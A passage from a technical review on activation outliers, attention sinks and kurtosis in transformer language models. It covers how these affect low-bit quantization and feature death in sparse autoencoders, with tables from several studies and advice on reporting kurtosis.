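The output includes v′ multiplied by the last attention weight. GPT-2 models trained with k′ and v′, called explicit attention biases, had no massive activations and performed about as well as ordinary ones. Softmax-1 is the special case in which k′ and v′ are both zero, because the extra score is then 0 and its exponential is the 1 in the denominator.

In 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran a broader set of tests, training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens and changing one part at a time. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

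| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with only queries and keys normalized at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
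| Gate that ignores the input, for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Normalizing a layer's output limits how much that layer can add to the residual stream. This prevents the largest values but doesn't remove attention sinks. DynamicTanh limits each number separately instead of dividing the whole vector by its size, so one huge value can no longer shrink all the others. With DynamicTanh, sinks became more common, and the model still used the first token as a fixed reference by some other means.

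A gate multiplies the output of attention by a factor calculated from the current token, so the model can reduce a head's contribution directly. With a separate gate for each channel or head, both the attention sinks and the huge activations nearly disappeared. A gate with fixed values, which can't respond to the text, did not have this effect. This supports the view that sinks help a model regulate how much each head contributes.

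The last row shows the reverse pattern. When the model trained only on predictions with a long text before them, sinks became much rarer, but the largest activation grew tenfold. Turning off weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, also tripled the largest activation to 12,275, though perplexity was slightly worse. We would expect neither result if activations grew only as large as a sink required. Once normalization has reduced the ordinary channels to almost nothing, increasing the largest value further changes little, so its exact size may have no function.

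These experiments tracked the largest activation, which is a poor measure of outlier channels. Gates can fix massive activations without fixing outlier channels, as happened in Qwen3-Next.

### When a redesign increases outliers

New architectures can also make outliers worse. An ordinary transformer adds up the outputs of all its layers with equal weight. Attention residuals replace this sum with a weighted average of the earlier layers' outputs, and each layer has its own weights. The weights come from a softmax and must add up to one, so this design applies that constraint across layers as well as across tokens.

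Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, tested this design by converting Llama 3.2 1B and continuing its training. They report that kurtosis rose from about 3 in the original model to above 100 in the first layer of the converted model and between 50 and 70 in the later layers. The largest activation rose from below 5 to as much as 28, and the attention sink at the first token became stronger.

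One remedy replaces both softmax functions with softmax-1 and gives less weight to layers whose attention heads mostly did nothing. Averaged over three models, this lowered average kurtosis by 96% and the largest activation by 82% compared with ordinary attention residuals. This is consistent with the idea that outliers grow when a network has no direct way to contribute nothing.

The comparison with the original model is less convincing. Mao and colleagues found massive activations in the same Llama model, so a maximum below 5 cannot describe its residual stream at the first token. The measurements probably come from another part of the network, or from an average that obscures that token's large values. The models were also trained as ordinary transformers and then adapted to a new design, so the results do not show how many outliers a model trained from scratch with attention residuals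 would have.

### Where the function goes

Deleting the massive activations ruins Llama 2, but this is poor evidence that transformers in general need large values. Llama 2's later layers learned their weights while those activations were present, and they rely on them as constants. A model that never had such outliers learns different weights and can be equally good.

When a model is trained without massive activations, we can often identify what replaced them. A gate can regulate attention directly, and an explicit bias can supply the constant that massive activations otherwise provide. Other models still use the first token as an attention sink but distinguish it from other tokens without a huge activation. Massive activations are therefore only one way to perform a function that is useful in most of these designs.

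There is less evidence about outlier channels. Macocco and colleagues found that these channels help many models predict common words, and a model without them must still learn that "the" is more common than "dinner". It could spread the same constant over hundreds of channels, where kurtosis could not detect it, and the rotation experiments suggest that this would work equally well. Researchers could test this by finding the direction that contributes most to the scores of common words in one of Park and colleagues' models and removing it. If accuracy fell as it does in Pythia, the constant would have moved to a new direction rather than disappeared.

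He and colleagues' equation offers a simpler check. If low kurtosis comes only from spreading the large values out, tokens should be as similar as before, and C should be large. If the common component has shrunk, similarity should fall together with kurtosis. In the models that He and colleagues trained with Adam, including those with their own block, layers with lower kurtosis tended to have less similar tokens, so at least part of the reduction in kurtosis seems to come from a smaller common component. The models with built-in rotations need the same measurement, because their kurtosis of 3 fits either explanation.

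Switching optimizers for fine-tuning seems to do little to reduce outliers in a pretrained model. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, but the differences were small. Engineers who want to compress a pretrained model still have to rotate its outliers, rescale them or store them separately.

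## What kurtosis predicts and what it misses

Measuring kurtosis takes only one run of ordinary text through an unquantized model, so it would be useful if kurtosis could predict how much performance the model loses when stored in fewer bits. It predicts this loss fairly well for some groups of models and fails for others, apparently because of what else differs between the models.

### Fifteen small models in 8 bits

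The best evidence for kurtosis comes from He and colleagues, who trained 15 language models with 125 million parameters each and then quantized their weights and activations to 8 bits (W8A8). They combined five ways of training with three designs: a standard block, a standard block with a gate that can reduce attention's output, and their own block without the usual normalization layers.

In the table, K is channel-RMS kurtosis averaged over layers, and "rise" is the increase in perplexity from full precision to 8 bits. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it, except that the SOAP models go back to the usual ε.

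| Training | Standard, K | Standard, rise | Gated, K | Gated, rise | Their block, K | Their block, rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, default settings | 25.6 | 47.4 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.37 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 90.4 | 28.8 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 0.63 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 2.1 | 12.0 | 0.64 |
| Larger ε | 43.6 | 201.0 | 16.0 | 0.76 | 6.0 | 0.73 |
| SOAP instead of Adam | 5.1 | 1.63 | 16.7 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.16 |

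The four standard models trained with Adam have a kurtosis between 25 and 61, and the perplexity of each worsens by more than 40 points. For the model with the lowest kurtosis, 1.2, perplexity worsens by only 0.16. The rank correlation between kurtosis and the increase in perplexity, calculated from these 15 pairs, is about 0.89, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by either measure gives the same order. Without the four models that collapsed, the correlation is still about 0.83.

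Higher kurtosis does not always go with a larger drop in performance, and no single threshold would work for all three designs. A kurtosis of 12.0 in the new block goes with a rise of 0.64, while a kurtosis of 5.1 in the standard block goes with a rise of 1.63. Two gated models with a kurtosis of 28.8 lose only 2 to 4 points, but a standard model with a kurtosis of 25.6 loses 47.

Kurtosis also doesn't correctly rank the four collapsed models by how much they lost, since the one with the highest kurtosis lost the least. Some of this is noise, because He and colleagues set the activation ranges from random samples of text. Over three repeats of the quantization, the default standard model's 8-bit perplexity averaged 63.4 with a standard deviation of 50.1.

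Averaging over layers also hides differences between them. In a model with twelve layers, an average of 25 could mean that every layer has a kurtosis of 25, or that one layer has 289 and the others have 1. One layer with very high kurtosis may be enough to ruin a model. Changing the block or the optimizer also changes much more than kurtosis, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from lowering kurtosis.

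### Six optimizers in 4 bits

Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues got a very different result in *Beyond Outliers* (2025). They trained models of six sizes, from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with up to six optimizers, and compared models that had reached the same validation loss. They then rounded the weights and inputs of every linear layer to 4 bits (W4A4), using one activation scale per token. The table shows the rounded models' average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would give about 33%.

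| Optimizer | 125M | 350M | 500M | 760M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 45.15 | 49.23 | 55.17 | 59.22 | 62.51 |
| Muon | 45.23 | 47.42 | 50.60 | 50.00 | 47.75 |
| PSGD | 47.39 | 50.09 | 54.01 | 52.11 | – |
| Scion | 46.04 | 49.80 | 52.14 | 53.74 | – |
| Shampoo | 45.68 | 53.93 | 55.65 | 59.26 | 63.88 |
| SOAP | 46.35 | 49.08 | 50.91 | 46.22 | – |

Shampoo's models had the highest max-median ratios, yet they kept the most accuracy at 350 million parameters and above. Muon's models had low ratios but did badly. At 1.5 billion parameters, the Muon model scored 47.75 and the Shampoo model 63.88, although the best full-precision models had scored 69.2 with Muon and 68.2 with Shampoo. Kurtosis was no better a predictor. Among the six models with 760 million parameters, neither statistic correlated much with accuracy.

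With only six models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to stand out from chance, so these data can't exclude a moderate relationship. The ranking also depends on the measure of damage. By test loss, Shampoo was the worst of the six at 125 million and 500 million parameters, even though its 500-million-parameter model had the highest accuracy.

The Muon result at 1.5 billion parameters is too large to dismiss in this way. Both models started with a test loss of about 2.6, and quantization raised it to 9.7 for Muon and 3.6 for Shampoo. Perplexity therefore rose more than a thousandfold for Muon and about threefold for Shampoo. Choosing between the two models by max-median ratio would have favored Muon, the one that quantization damaged more.

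### Inherited error and new error

To find out why, Vlassis and colleagues followed the rounding error through the network. Let f be one step of the original model and f′ the same step after quantization. The original step receives h, but the quantized one receives h′, which already contains errors from earlier steps. The total error in the output, f′(h′) − f(h), splits exactly into two parts:

a = ½ [f′(h′) − f′(h)] + ½ [f(h′) − f(h)]

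b = ½ [f′(h′) − f(h′)] + ½ [f′(h) − f(h)]

The first part, a, is inherited error, caused by the change in the input. The second, b, is new error, caused by rounding within the step. Squaring the total and dividing by the squared size of the original output gives the relative error R, which has three terms:

R = A + B + C

A = ‖a‖² / ‖f(h)‖², B = ‖b‖² / ‖f(h)‖², C = 2 (a · b) / ‖f(h)‖²

A is the inherited term, B is the new term, and C is the interaction between them. Suppose a step doubles a single number, and quantization changes the factor from 2 to 2.1. If the input is 1.2 instead of 1, the output is 2.52 instead of 2. The error is 0.52, of which 0.41 is inherited and 0.11 is new. R is 0.068, the sum of 0.042 for A, 0.003 for B and 0.023 for C. The interaction is large here because both errors have the same sign. In a vector with thousands of channels, two unrelated errors are nearly at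 right angles, so C is close to zero.

In the 760-million-parameter models, A accounted for most of R at nearly every step, whichever optimizer was used. We should expect this in a deep network, because each step adds one new error and passes on the errors from all earlier steps. How fast those earlier errors grow depends on the gain, which is A divided by the previous step's R.

A simplified calculation shows how much the gain matters. Suppose every step adds a new error e and multiplies the inherited error by a gain g, with no interaction. After 100 steps, the total is

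e (1 + g + g² + … + g⁹⁹)

With a gain of 1, the total error is 100e, and only 1% of it is new. The total is about 2,600e with a gain of 1.05 and about 20e with a gain of 0.95. If outliers made a model's new error ten times as large but its gain was 0.95, its total would be about 200e, far less than that of a model without outliers whose gain was 1.05. Kurtosis can help predict e, but it contains no information about the gain, g.

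In a linear layer, the gain depends mainly on direction. A weight matrix amplifies some directions more than others, and the relative error grows if the matrix amplifies the error more than the original activations. Models trained with Muon had the highest gains in their linear layers, and those trained with AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. Muon makes its weight updates equally strong in every direction. This might leave its layers with fewer directions that damp an error, but this is a guess.

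Across the six models, R at the network's output correlated strongly with accuracy. But an engineer has to build the quantized model to compute R, and could then test that model's accuracy directly. R is therefore more useful for finding where the error grows than for predicting accuracy loss in advance.

Muon's problem also seems specific to rounding a finished model. Vlassis and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Muon and 4-bit rounding from the start, using a method that also rotates and clips the activations. The model scored 67.1, only about two points below full precision.

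### Differences between the two studies

It is tempting to call these results contradictory, but the experiments had little in common.

| | He and colleagues | Vlassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 8 | 4 |
| Activation scales | Set in advance from sample texts | One per token |
| Statistic | Channel-RMS kurtosis | Per-token kurtosis and max-median ratio |
| Where measured | Residual stream, averaged over layers | Output of the last block |
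| Models | OPT with three kinds of block | One design, based on OLMo 2 |
| Before quantization | Perplexity from 14.7 to 16.0 | Equal validation loss |

The number of bits may matter most. The 1.5-billion-parameter models have a width of 2,304, so each token has 2,304 activations. If these are normally distributed, the largest is typically about 3.5 standard deviations. A symmetric 4-bit grid then has steps of half a standard deviation, and rounding adds an error of about 2% of the token's energy. With 8 bits, the error is about 0.006%, roughly 330 times smaller.

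At 8 bits, a model without outliers has hardly any new error for later layers to amplify, and outliers are the obvious source of large errors. At 4 bits, every model has substantial error at every layer, so how much later layers amplify it matters much more. We therefore expect kurtosis to be a better predictor at 8 bits than at 4.

Where kurtosis is measured could also matter. Kurtosis at the last block is weak evidence of a problem in the second layer, and in many models the most extreme values disappear before the end of the network, so a measurement at the last block could miss them.

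The choice of optimizer doesn't reliably predict how well a model quantizes either. He and colleagues got their best 8-bit models with SOAP, but the 760-million-parameter model that Vlassis and colleagues trained with SOAP had the lowest 4-bit accuracy in its group. Park and colleagues got their best 4-bit results with Muon, but only after also changing the normalization gains and the embeddings. Applying both quantization schemes to one set of models, and measuring both kinds of kurtosis at every layer, would show which of these differences matters.

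### A 4-bit collapse while weight kurtosis fell

Kurtosis can also mislead when it is used to follow a single model through training. In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) tested all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160m, a 160-million-parameter language model. Armstrong rounded each checkpoint's weights to 4 bits, with one scale for every group of 128 weights, and did not round the activations. The gap in the table is the percentage by which rounding raised perplexity.

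| Training step | Full-precision perplexity | 4-bit gap | 8-bit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 42.8 | 5.9% | 0.06% |
| 77,000 | 33.4 | 12.7% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% |
| 120,000 | 34.9 | 158.4% | 0.56% |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% |

The 4-bit model collapsed during the last 60,000 steps, after the full-precision model had stopped improving. Armstrong measured the excess kurtosis of the weights at 16 checkpoints. It rose to 27.9 by about step 87,000, then dropped to 3.3 by the end of training, while the gap between the two models kept growing. Anyone watching only weight kurtosis would have thought the model was becoming easier to quantize.

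Armstrong concludes that the accumulation of outliers does not cause the collapse. The measurements support this for outliers in the weights, at least on average. They leave open a role for outliers in the activations, which Armstrong did not measure. If rounding changes the weight in channel j by εⱼ, the error in a layer's output is

Σ εⱼ xⱼ

An activation of 60 multiplies the rounding error of its weight by 60. As activation outliers grow, a model could therefore become more fragile even if its weights become more evenly distributed. He et al. found that outlier channels do develop in Pythia models during training, so this possibility needs testing.

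Armstrong also describes 8-bit rounding as immune to the problem and infers that the final weights happen to fit the 16 levels of the 4-bit grid badly. But the 8-bit gap grew about sevenfold between steps 77,000 and 143,000. In the final model, rounding adds 1.82 to the cross-entropy loss at 4 bits and 0.0079 at 8 bits, a ratio of about 230. The 4-bit steps are about 17 times as wide for the same range, so the squared rounding error should be up to 290 times as large. A model that had become more sensitive to small weight changes of any kind would therefore show much the same gaps.

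The experiment is a clear case of kurtosis falling while a quantized model got much worse, but it covers only one small model and would need repeating on others.

### Lowering kurtosis on purpose

If high kurtosis itself makes a model harder to quantize, reducing it without changing anything else should make quantization easier. Rotations allow this test because they leave the full-precision model's output unchanged.

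*KurTail* (Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2025) learned rotations that bring kurtosis close to 1.8, the value for a uniform distribution, in which all values within a range are equally common. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A uniform distribution suits an evenly spaced quantization grid because it uses every level equally often, and it is less sensitive to small errors in the step size.

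The method works as follows:

1. Run several hundred sample texts through the original model, and store the inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks of every layer.
2. Pass these vectors through a rotation followed by RMSNorm, and calculate the kurtosis of the result.
3. Adjust the rotation for 100 steps to bring that kurtosis closer to 1.8, with an optimizer that only allows rotations.
4. Merge the finished rotation into the model's weights, and then quantize.

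All layers share the residual stream, so they also share this rotation. The researchers learned a second set of rotations for the attention values in the same way, and used fixed rotations at a few other points.

The table shows results with weights, activations, and stored attention keys and values all quantized to 4 bits. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. QuaRot uses random rotations, and SpinQuant learns rotations that reduce the model's final loss.

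| Method | Llama 3 8B, perplexity | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 70B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 6.1 | 63.2% | 76.3% |
| No rotation | 166.3 | 23.3% | – |
| QuaRot | 8.5 | 47.4% | 62.9% |
| SpinQuant | 7.4 | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| KurTail | 7.2 | 57.3% | 73.1% |

Lowering kurtosis worked about as well as optimizing the final loss in the 8-billion-parameter model, and it needed much less memory. For the 70-billion-parameter model, KurTail ran on one GPU, while SpinQuant needs at least four. SpinQuant scored lower than random rotations there, so something may have gone wrong in that run, and KurTail's 14-point advantage probably overstates the benefit. On Llama 2 7B, SpinQuant did better than KurTail, scoring 34.8% on MMLU compared with 32.9%.

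This is better evidence that kurtosis matters than a correlation across different models, and it fits the results of Vlassis and colleagues. A rotation does not change how strongly a weight matrix can amplify a vector, so it mainly reduces the new error at each layer. Models trained with different optimizers can differ in both new error and amplification.

Even within one model, kurtosis only roughly predicts which transformation suits a layer. *Adaptive Layer-Wise Transformations for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025) used a search to choose between a rotation and a more general linear transformation for each layer of Llama 2 7B. The search chose a rotation for most attention layers whose weights had an excess kurtosis below 2. But it chose both options at both high and low values, so no kurtosis threshold cleanly separated them.

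Another approach is to penalize kurtosis during training. Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens and added the kurtosis of each layer's output to the training loss. They tried this alone and with quantization-aware training, in which the model trains with rounded activations and learns where to clip them. The table gives perplexity on web text with simple rounding of the weights.

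| Training | Full precision or 4-bit activations only | 4-bit weights and activations | 3-bit weights, 4-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.6 | 11,855 | 17,187 |
| Kurtosis penalty | 23.7 | 8,140 | 19,665 |
| Quantization-aware | 24.3 | 27.8 | 46.5 |
| Quantization-aware with kurtosis penalty | 24.1 | 24.9 | 30.5 |

In the first column, the two quantization-aware models already have 4-bit activations, and the other two are at full precision. The penalty alone left the 4-bit model useless, probably because the penalty acted on the outputs of linear layers, while the quantizer rounds their inputs. Most of those inputs come from the residual stream. The penalty could therefore have lowered kurtosis in the outputs and left outliers in the inputs.

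The penalty helped when the model also trained with rounded activations. Without the penalty, the weights grew very large to compensate for clipped inputs and were then hard to round. Large weights tend to produce heavy-tailed outputs, so penalizing those outputs kept the weights smaller. The benefit was less consistent in a 300-million-parameter model, where the penalty lowered perplexity from 32.6 to 31.7 with 4-bit weights but slightly raised it with 3-bit weights.

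### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

Outliers interfere with sparse autoencoders as well as with quantization. Researchers use these autoencoders to split a model's activations into many features, ideally with one recognizable meaning each. An autoencoder computes a score for every feature, keeps a few of the positive scores, and uses them to approximate the original activations. A feature that is not active on any input is called dead, and it wastes part of the autoencoder's capacity.

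Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated why the same autoencoder had almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They trace the difference to channels with a large mean that hardly varies. At the start of training, the score of a feature with weight vector w is

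w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where μ is the average activation vector. The first term is the same for every input. If it is strongly negative, no input can make the score positive, and the feature is dead before training begins.

The right diagnostic is therefore the size of the mean compared with the size of the variation:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here σ is the vector of the channels' standard deviations. For features with random initial weights and a test on 100,000 inputs, Simon and colleagues derive the share of features whose scores are never positive:

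share = Φ(−4.26 / γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 4.26 is roughly how many standard deviations the largest of 100,000 normal values lies above the mean. The formula gives about 0.001% for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15. Many more features die in autoencoders that keep only the k highest scores, because a feature's score must then also exceed those of other features.

Across 454 combinations of models and layers, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that never had a positive score, and 0.89 with the share that never made the top k. Subtracting the mean reduced dead features, as predicted. In ESM3, a protein model, it reduced them from 83% to nearly zero at the start of training.

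Kurtosis would be a poor substitute for γ. In the earlier 1,000-channel matrix with one channel fixed at 30, channel-RMS kurtosis is 225, but γ is only about 0.95, so almost no features would start out with permanently negative scores. If instead all 1,000 channels have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, channel-RMS kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value, but γ is 5 and a fifth of the features would be dead.

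Both constant channels and spikes at individual tokens raise the kurtosis of He et al., so Simon and colleagues aren't quite right to describe it as a measure of the spikes. More importantly, kurtosis measures how unevenly the energy is spread over channels, whereas γ measures how much of the total energy is constant. That share is γ² / (1 + γ²), or 96% when γ is 5.

Simon and colleagues calculated a different kurtosis, for each channel across tokens, and it showed where their formula overestimated the number of dead features. In one layer of ESM3 with heavy tails, the largest fluctuation in a feature's score was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, enough to activate some features that the formula counts as dead.

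γ is also not sufficient on its own. In Evo1, a genomic model, 73% of features were still dead at the start of training after the researchers subtracted the mean. Four of the 4,096 directions held 99% of the variance, so only features aligned with them could enter the top k.

### What to report with a kurtosis value

Engineers who report kurtosis should state whether they computed it over all entries, per token or per channel, and which mean, if any, they subtracted. Ideally, the choice matches the quantizer, with kurtosis computed per token if each token has its own scale, or within blocks if each small block does.

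Kurtosis also depends on where in the network it is measured. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) studies language models that look up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens. In a Qwen model, the stored vectors had a kurtosis of 2.94, almost exactly that of a bell curve. After multiplication by one weight matrix, their kurtosis was 93.5. A report should therefore give the layer, the matrix and whether kurtosis was measured before or after normalization, and it should show the worst layer as well as the average.

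Anyone reporting kurtosis should also say how many texts they sampled, how long the texts were, and whether each text began with a start marker. They should give a separate figure for the first token.

A report of kurtosis should also include the largest channel's share of the energy and the model's width, which together show how far one channel dominates. For that channel, the constant share μ² / (μ² + σ²) shows whether subtracting the mean would remove most of the problem. Dong and colleagues also track the fraction of values that a 4-bit format rounds to zero, which directly measures how much small detail the format loses.

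None of these figures replaces a measurement of the model's output, because a larger error inside the network does not always cause a larger error in its output. In the same Qwen experiment, researchers added errors of equal energy in different directions to the stored vectors. Errors in one set of directions changed the result of the lookup 1.6 times as much as errors in another, but changed the model's predictions slightly less.

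A good direct measure of quantization's effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and the quantized model. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) tests whether one can predict this divergence from the rounding errors and the model's gradients. The predictions worked well for comparisons between similar methods. After calibration on groups of 128 weights, the measured divergence for other group sizes was between 96% and 101% of the prediction.

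Absolute predictions were much less reliable. The measured divergence was 85–88% of the predicted value on one set of texts but 56–58% on another, and the top 5% of texts accounted for up to 24% of the prediction. Engineers should therefore compare quantization methods on the same texts and report both the average error and how much it varies between texts.
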